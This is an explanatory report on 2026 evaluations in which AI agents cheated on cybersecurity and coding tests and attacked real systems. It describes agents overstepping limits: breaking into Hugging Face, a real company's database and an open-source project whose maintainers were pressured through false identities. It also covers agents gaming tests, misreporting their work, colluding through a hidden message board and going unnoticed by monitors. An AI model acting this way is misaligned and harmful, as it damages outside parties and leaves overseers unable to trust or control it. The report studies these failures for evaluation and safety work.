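Long transcripts are one reason monitors miss cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks for the security company Dreadnode. Their AI judge did well on short transcripts but overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands, had the judge reconsider cases where it and the program disagreed, and sent unresolved cases to a person.

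A monitor may also miss more cheating in some models than in others. Opus 4.7 often wrote no reasoning before it cheated, so AISI's monitor had less evidence to judge from, which could have lowered that model's measured cheating rate. Missing reasoning can't fully explain the differences between models, because AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and both had higher rates than Opus 4.7.

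Agents commonly cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking or gaining extra privileges on a system that wasn't the target, and probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. Sometimes that system was the one the agent was running on. Agents often tried more than one method, occasionally within a single run. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched online, while the Claude models tended to bypass the restrictions of their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in.

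A cheating rate gives all violations the same weight, so a web search for a walkthrough counts as much as an agent's attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI says that attempt, made during an impossible task, could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

### Asking the model

AISI tested the easiest way to detect cheating, which is to ask the model whether it had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted to the action but said it was allowed. An admission can help an evaluator find the relevant part of a transcript, but a denial is very weak evidence that the model followed the rules.

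Reading the chain of thought is more informative, but it leaves large gaps. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. The amount of reasoning Opus 4.7 writes varies by action and is often none, so the 87% figure doesn't show that it was concealing anything. In other cases, the model wrote out its reasoning and still broke the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrote reasoning about whether a particular step would break the rules, then took a different prohibited step.

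Asking a model in advance whether it would cheat is a poor way to predict whether it will. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models hypothetical dilemmas at work, each with an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down the shortcut all 200 times. They then gave it small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass them all. It cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, each time by changing its program to satisfy the faulty test. Kimi K3 also rejected every hypothetical shortcut, but cheated in 83 of 120 attempts at the programming tasks.

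### Whether more capable models cheat more

AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. It inferred that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour.

This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Five models from two developers are too few to show much of a trend, and AISI did not compare versions of one model that had been trained differently. Together, the two Claude models cheated in 8.4% of runs and the three OpenAI models in 12.7%, which is what one would expect if training mattered.

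Other evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Kouremetis and colleagues tested many more models and also found no systematic relationship. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two studies of programming in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one developer's models were an exception in each. It also cites a third study in which more capable models cheated less.

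The claim about training is better supported. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research taught versions of o3 that their grader rewarded one thing and people wanted another. As training progressed, the model increasingly chose what the grader rewarded. Training also seems able to reduce the behaviour. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

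Cheating may do more harm as models improve, even if its rate stays flat. AISI points out that a more capable model could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work.

### Correcting the score

Once evaluators have found the cheating, they have to decide what to do with those runs. Suppose that a model makes N attempts, of which S are honest successes, C are successes that involved cheating, and F are failures that involved cheating. The score could be any of these:

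- (S + C) / N, if cheating counts as success
- S / N, if cheating counts as failure
- S / (N − C − F), if evaluators discard every run with cheating

When Kouremetis and colleagues gave their 22 models no rule about cheating, the totals were N = 506, S = 132, C = 78 and F = 89. The three scores are therefore 41.5%, 26.1% and 38.9%.

Evaluators usually count cheating as failure, but this can understate what a model could have done honestly. When Kouremetis and colleagues reran the same tasks with an instruction to solve them legitimately, the share of honest successes rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's honest successes rose from 8 to 20 out of 23 tasks. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from differences of four tasks or fewer, but Opus 4.8 gained 12.

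The 26.1% may be too low for another reason. The audit flagged any web search that named the competition a task came from, whether or not the search turned up a solution. Some models may have searched, found nothing useful and then solved the task themselves.

Discarding runs in which the model cheated avoids assuming that it would otherwise have failed, but it can bias the result. Agents may cheat more on tasks they find hard, which would leave a disproportionate share of easy tasks in the remaining runs.

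All these corrections depend on finding the cheating first. CAISI has three models review each transcript, rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and give the relevant message numbers. It reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and having people dismiss the false alarms. Giving the reviewers the intended solution also helped a great deal, because competition builders hide flags in so many ways that a legitimate route can look like a shortcut.

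CAISI suggests that evaluators find and discard the affected runs by hand if cheating is rare, and build an automatic check into the scoring if it is common. CAISI also repairs the tasks. On CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a specified flaw in a server, but some passed by knocking the server offline in a way unrelated to the flaw. CAISI added a rule that this counts as a failure, and has been working to adopt a version of the benchmark with better-protected servers. Because repairing a task changes the test, evaluators who want to compare a new model with an old one have to run both again.

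Reading transcripts can lead evaluators to raise a score as well as lower it. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from an airline customer service benchmark and found that its scores understated leading agents' reliability by nearly 50% because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Evaluators sometimes cannot correct a result for cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI uses 80%. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

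METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 22 models on Cybench tasks, no rule stated | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 41.5% | over 270 hours |
| Count as failure | 26.1% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5–40) |
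| Discard | 38.9% | 71 hours (95% interval 13–11,400) |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. Long tasks largely determine where a model's success rate falls to half, so the upper end of the resulting interval was more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That judgment rested on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an independent test relied partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

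The same model did not stand out in AISI's study, where GPT-5.4 cheated more often. METR notes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate from one set of tests is therefore hard to apply to another.

### Honest misunderstanding

Vague rules may explain some of this behaviour. When Kouremetis and colleagues gave their models no rule about cheating, 161 of the 167 flagged runs involved searching the web for a solution, which the prompt did not prohibit. Those runs spoil the capability score but are poor evidence that a model would break a rule.

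Evaluators have also written rules that were incomplete or too broad. CAISI discovered that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags online. On CVE-Bench, it banned looking up more details of a flaw in terms so broad that they seemed to cover downloading the program's source code, even though CAISI considered such downloads perfectly reasonable.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI similarly attributed GPT-5.6's misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. Hacking exercises may make this worse. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that a model may treat them as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

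Clear rules reduced cheating in the Dreadnode tests but did not end it, so misunderstanding was not the whole explanation. With no rule, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks. An instruction not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files cut this to 18.6%. A harsher version, which listed the prohibited actions, said that the evaluators were watching and threatened automatic failure, cut it to 8.5%. The threat may have contributed as much to this last drop as the clearer wording did. Even with the harsher version, eight models passed at least one task by cheating. In seven cases, a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and broke it anyway.

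On these tasks, vague rules could explain at most about three-quarters of the attempts. The true share is probably lower, because a model might stop when told to even if it already knew the action was unwelcome.

Ozer and Nti provide the clearest support for the innocent reading. They added a short instruction to their programming tasks, telling the models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in 280 attempts with the instruction, whereas five of the seven had cheated in 88% of comparable attempts without it.

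But in 97% of the cheating episodes, those five models had recognised in their reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. In 34% they called the approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% they considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. The original instructions did conflict, since they told agents to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. The added wording made clear which took priority and gave the agents a way to finish without passing every test. The result shows that the models could follow a clear priority, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they had thought they were allowed to ignore the specification.

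Older evidence is less favourable to the models. In 2025, METR added instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated. According to the figures that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and when METR asked it not to cheat. There were only 20 runs per prompt, but if o3 had misunderstood what was allowed, asking it not to cheat should have reduced the cheating. On a different task, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan had followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcut was fine.

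An agent's report afterwards can help separate these cases, because an agent that believes it has permission has no obvious reason to hide what it did. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes and at least partly disclosed it in the rest. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its attempts and never gave a clear explanation. In 64 of its reports, it stated or implied that its program followed the specification. That is stronger evidence of concealment than silence, which could mean only that the model saw nothing worth mentioning.

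## The 2026 tests in which models acted against real systems

In 2026, AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed cybersecurity tests in which agents had attacked real people or organisations. Most cheating, by contrast, spoils a score but harms nobody outside the test. The evaluators had told the agents to attack something, but not the systems they attacked. The cases differ in how the agents reached the internet, what the evaluators had told them about it, and who noticed the attacks.

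### AISI's comparison of two ranges

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one when its agents acted outside the test's scope. The seven models had to retrieve a flag from the simulated networks. They had internet access with no rules on its use, and the cyber classifiers were off.

AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs, and traced most of them to a long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced a diagram of that effort from AISI's technical report, with a timeline covering about 34 hours. The agent searched the internet for words related to the exercise and found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It then proposed a malicious change to the project's code and used false identities to pressure the volunteers who run the project to accept it.

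GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one run. According to OpenAI, the agent used real accounts and outside services while looking for a way into the range, and it put attack code on a publicly accessible server. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though this depends partly on what counts as harm. The agent's attack briefly gave it access to a system belonging to a member of the public, the isolated environment in which that person tested the agent's code. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

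After the security alert on July 28, AISI disabled internal access to the most capable models. It also worked with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to remove what the agents had left there.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had opened the internet connection and disabled the classifiers. He is right that the risk was foreseeable, but AISI recorded no such action in the other 112 runs, so these conditions made the behaviour possible but not inevitable. In October, AISI published a separate analysis of why Mythos 5 acted this way.

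### Nine runs in 43

Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of AISI's runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Nine of the 10 affected runs were Mythos 5's, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Other five models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

If the runs were independent and the two named models were equally likely to go out of scope, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time. This is some evidence that Mythos 5 was more likely to go out of scope on this task. The other five models never went out of scope, but their results are less informative because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that goes out of scope in 10% of runs would still have about a 39% chance of staying in scope for all nine.

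The runs were not independent, because some agents used messages, accounts and a login token that others had left in public. If, hypothetically, three of the nine Mythos 5 agents went out of scope only because of what an earlier agent had left, the rate without that material would have been 6 in 43, or 14%. The measured rate might have been higher if AISI had continued the test, since later agents would have had more material to find, and lower if AISI had cleaned up after every run.

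AISI's mistakes in some prompts probably affected the rate too. Suppose a model goes out of scope in 40% of runs with incorrect prompts and 10% of runs with correct ones. If a third of the prompts are incorrect, its overall rate is 20% instead of 10%.

Counting actions would be even less reliable than counting runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but AISI says the 19 were not separate incidents and fell into a few connected groups. An analyst who divided the same episode more finely would get a higher total. The figures are good evidence that Mythos 5 repeatedly went out of scope on this task, but they don't provide a rate that can be applied to other tasks.

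### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching old transcripts for incidents and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In every run, the agent's objective was to retrieve a flag from a fictional target in a test that Irregular built. The models had no cyber classifiers, but Anthropic explained when it disclosed the first three incidents that they kept their safety training. The prompts defined no scope and included a false statement that there was no internet access.

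Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7. In all four, the agent had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked the real company with the same name. The agents obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository without targeting a particular company. The package stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The agent had no information about the company when it published the package, so even careful target selection could not have controlled who was affected.

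An internal research model was also unable to reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others. If the model was trying to stop but had no way to, the test's design was partly to blame.

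After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an automated search had already missed one incident. Many of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so dividing the seven runs by that total would give a meaningless rate.

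In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It has since withdrawn that judgment and now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

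### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular's mistake also affected tests of other developers' models. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a capture-the-flag exercise. The model was running with reduced safeguards, and the instructions again said it had no internet access. The website's address matched the name of the fictional target. The model exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for operating the site. When OpenAI disclosed the incident on August 4, Irregular had not found any effect beyond the site's own data.

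Two days later, The Information reported a similar case at Meta. Mann writes in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), but unnamed sources supplied the model's name and the claim that it changed the company's systems. An Irregular spokesperson called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to a Reuters report carried by The News.

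Anthropic's four incidents and the ones at OpenAI and Meta therefore seem to have resulted from one tester's faulty environment, so they probably count as one containment failure rather than six. They provide more evidence about the models, because three companies trained these models separately and models from all three attacked real systems when the connection was open. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many agents had the same open connection and left real systems alone.

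### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case involved far more agents, which were working on ExploitGym tasks without OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI had blocked their direct access to the internet, but they could download software packages from an internal store.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. On July 8, agents began leaving messages for one another through the package store, and some reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Agents using the research model carried out most of the attack.

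Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

Agents were much more likely to join the attack once they were on the board. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Agents read one another's requests, took on assignments and were generally inclined to help their peers, so their decisions were not independent, and a few early choices could influence hundreds of later ones.

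Many of the agents thought their tasks were impossible. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting the assigned flaws. But they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and that they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there. OpenAI said the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits better with the fact that the agents could already produce the flags, although some of the 700 may have wanted solutions as well. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Some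 also tried to mislead the scoring.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

Fox Business' *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach itself. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before OpenAI found any sign that its agents were involved. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its research systems, and the next day it found evidence linking its agents to the breach.

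OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package store. They took it offline and blocked the routes they had found.

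OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents created the new message board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the earlier messages. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

### How much the investigation could establish

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 long transcripts, including the agents' original chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board. They could not read all of this themselves in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers could not question the research model that had done most of the hacking.

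They were also not fully independent of OpenAI, which agreed the scope with them in advance and could redact non-public information. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI also invited them back twice and provided more data after they pointed out gaps, which led them to expand and revise their findings.

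Their exact counts are therefore uncertain, particularly those that rely on an AI model to classify messages. The finding that hundreds of agents cooperated on the attack is much more certain, because the agents' own messages and reasoning support it. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the best public evidence on training comes from OpenAI's own report.

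### Comparing the causes

The three best-documented cases had different network arrangements, so an open connection cannot fully explain why the agents acted against real systems. The obstacles the agents faced were more similar.

| | AISI's ranges | Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Open on purpose | Open by mistake | Closed, but agents found a way out |
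| Instructions | Permitted networks listed, but no rules for internet use | No scope, and a false statement that there was no internet | Exploit an assigned flaw in an assigned program |
| Obstacle | Hard task, sometimes with the wrong instructions | Target often difficult or impossible to reach | Many tasks apparently impossible |
| Contact between agents | Some used what others had left | None | About 1,200 used a message board |
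| First detection | AISI's security monitoring, after three days | Anthropic's reviews, after as long as seven months | Hugging Face, within days |

The strongest evidence that impossible tasks contributed comes from ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had no correct answer from any model after many attempts. But these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

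This does not prove that agents used the board only because their tasks were impossible. Agents with unsolved tasks probably also worked for longer, which gave them more time to explore. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had a larger budget of reasoning tokens. To separate the two effects, evaluators could give agents the same budget on possible and impossible tasks and compare how often the agents went out of scope.

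In Anthropic's incidents, the agents in at least five of the seven runs had trouble reaching their intended target before they turned to real systems. Obstacles don't fully explain the behavior, because some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed, and an agent that is stuck can report failure instead.

Vague rules explain some cases better than others. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated the scope. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI's agents did "genie behavior" because they found loopholes in the rules.

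Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the Hugging Face attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. The loophole explanation therefore does not work for this attack, though clearer instructions might have prevented some of the others.

Persistence increases the risk because an agent that works longer has more chances to go out of scope. If an agent has a 1% chance of doing so in each hour, independently of the other hours, its chance is about 10% over 10 hours and about 29% over 34 hours. Evaluators who increase the token budget to measure a model's full ability may therefore also increase the risk to outsiders. AISI and Anthropic both describe agents that kept searching for another route when the intended one failed.

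Training may have made this worse at OpenAI. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching a goal by tampering with their environment. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. That model had also trained while agents were using the earlier message board. If training taught the agents to look for routes like these, evaluators could give them less reason to do so by repairing the tasks, but this would not remove the learned behavior.

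Contact between agents made the Hugging Face attack much larger, because agents could reproduce one another's discoveries and an agent that found the board late could join an attack already in progress. Contact was not necessary for an attack, however, since each of Anthropic's seven agents worked alone.

Poor monitoring gave agents more time to do damage, though it did not cause them to go out of scope. An alert, like the one OpenAI received in June, helps only if the people who receive it know when to stop the run.

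## What the models believed about their targets and their permission

Several of the agents that attacked real systems wrote in their reasoning that the systems were simulated. If they believed this, the attacks may reveal little about how the same models would treat a system they knew to be real. To use the incidents as evidence of propensity, evaluators therefore need to find out what the agents believed and whether they had good reason to.

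Suppose a demolition crew knocks down an occupied house. The crew made an honest mistake if it checked the house and somebody gave it false papers. Its reasoning was biased if it saw lights in the windows and decided they must be on a timer. It was reckless if it wasn't sure and went ahead anyway. In all three cases, the crew could say afterwards that it thought the house was empty.

An agent's belief about whether a target is real is separate from its belief about whether it has permission to attack that target. Professional security testers attack real systems with the owner's consent, and an evaluator can put part of a simulated network off limits. An agent can therefore recognise that a target is real and still wrongly believe that it is allowed to attack.

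### Four ways to investigate a belief

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four methods the company used on three of its four incidents. The simplest is to read the chain of thought, though it is incomplete.

Researchers can also ask the model follow-up questions. They cut off a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and collect its answers. The answers depend on the wording. For example, "What's going on?" often drew a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

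In resampling, researchers edit the transcript, for example by adding a sign that a website is real, and let the model continue from there many times. They compare how often it takes the harmful action with and without the edit. This method doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, but the edits may look artificial, and in longer replays another model has to simulate the tools' responses. The transcript also contains everything the agent did before the edit, so a model that has been attacking for hours may keep attacking despite the edit.

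The last method examines activations, the numerical states inside a model as it processes text. One tool describes an activation in a paragraph, and another measures how closely the activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. The first tool's descriptions can contain fabricated details and the second tool only scores single words, so Anthropic gives more weight to results where the two agree.

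Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But a model can't report a bias it hasn't detected, so resampling is probably the better test of what drives its actions. Language models graded most of the results, so differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Mythos 5 explains away the evidence

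The Mythos 5 agent that published a malicious software package generally described its surroundings as a simulation. To test whether the model could have recognized that they were real, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the run, the agent had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

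This comparison is not quite fair to the agent, because the researchers asked the fresh instances directly, while the agent commented only when it chose to. But the agent's silence can't explain most of the gap, because even among the outputs on which it took a position, it called only about one in 70 real.

The false statement about internet access could excuse the agent for dismissing a few signs that its environment was real, but not so many. In the earlier example, one sign raised an agent's belief that the internet was real from 1% to 2%. Seven independent signs of the same strength would raise it from 1% to 56%. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

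Shortly after the agent committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40% after compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the agent can keep working. The agent's stated belief therefore seems to have depended heavily on what was in its context.

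The agent also answered differently depending on who it thought would read the reply. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers that the researchers described as private notes. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

Anthropic then made the environment look more real. At the point where the agent was about to commit to its plan, this raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The agent acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of replays with or without this change. In one replay, it noted that the package site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

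An unambiguous notice had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation, the agent never published the package by the original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. This is evidence against complete indifference to real harm, since an indifferent agent would have had no reason to change course.

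Reminders of the scope worked only briefly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then counted how many replays stopped:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Latest message | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Evaluators should therefore be wary of relying on a single statement of scope at the start of a run that may last 34 hours. But these replays began when the agent was already close to a harmful action, and a clear scope in the original prompt might have kept it from getting that far.

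The activations are weaker evidence, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves. Of the 234 actions where the agent's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 had activations that the descriptive tool linked to a real environment. The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless. But the model was writing out an argument for continuing in those answers, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

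### Opus 4.7 knows the target is real

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its situation more accurately but still attacked. When Anthropic asked it at several points in the attack whether its target was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also claimed authorisation 75% of the time, reasoning that the company's site was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target.

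The replays separate the two beliefs. Anthropic changed the transcript in three ways and measured how often the agent went on to interact with the company's system:

| Change to the transcript | Read pages or data only | Changed data, scanned or tried to get round a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Domain record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the system denying permission | 21% | 2% | 23% |
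| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The published percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, the domain record reduced the total by one, from 33 to 32, while the banner reduced it to 11. The agent already knew the company was real but was wrong about whether it had permission, so more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

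This makes Opus 4.7 easier to correct than Mythos 5, but it doesn't excuse the original mistake. The agent questioned who owned the system, or whether it had authorisation, in only 1.5% of replays. When asked to divide its belief among three explanations, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A careful tester who saw a one-in-four chance that a company had never agreed to take part would ask before downloading its users' data.

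When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that it had no permission. The question strongly suggests that answer, so the admissions are weak evidence that the model knew this before being asked.

### Agents that had no way to stop

Anthropic's internal research model tested whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 had not done. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reasoned for roughly 50,000 tokens before concluding that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Some evidence did support this, such as implausibly fast replies. But fresh instances judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of a real system, while the agent itself had judged 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

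The agent eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped, but this may have been luck. Only 5.5% of replays from that point stopped within ten actions. If every block of ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, some runs might never stop. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, every replay stopped.

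The model also stopped readily when it had a proper way to do so. In another set of replays, the instructions offered a command for ending the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. After losing its target, the model used the command within four turns every time. When replays started from the point where it was deliberating about the internet, it used the command within ten turns in 40% of them.

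During its actual run, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and recognised that it could no longer finish. Its command to abort failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and it tried to give up seven more times. After the first failure, it looked for other ways to reach the target, then broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

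The agent tried to quit because the task was impossible, not out of caution. It raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages. It never called the environment simulated, but it treated the machines as part of the exercise and always said it had authorisation when asked. A working exit would probably have prevented this attack, and perhaps the research model's too, but it would not have improved either model's judgment about whom it could attack.

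| Model | What it said about the target | What it said about permission | What reliably stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Part of the exercise | An unambiguous notice that the host was real, for the original route |
| Internal research model | Replica, with other competitors' targets | In scope | A statement in its reasoning that the environment was real, or a way to end the task early on |
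| Opus 4.7 | Real | Permitted | An operator's note prohibiting access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Permitted | Not tested |

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, based on chains of thought in which the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

By September, the company had decided that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said its analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The first account also did not fit Opus 4.7 well, because that model had written that its target was real.

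The new account still relies partly on what the models say, but also on whether their actions match it. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The attack became less common only when the evidence against that belief was unambiguous.

### AISI's October analysis

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presents similar work on the Mythos 5 agent that used false identities to pressure an open-source maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from a compaction summary of the agent's work, taken just before it submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They then either let the model continue for 50 turns with simulated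 tools or asked it about the maintainer.

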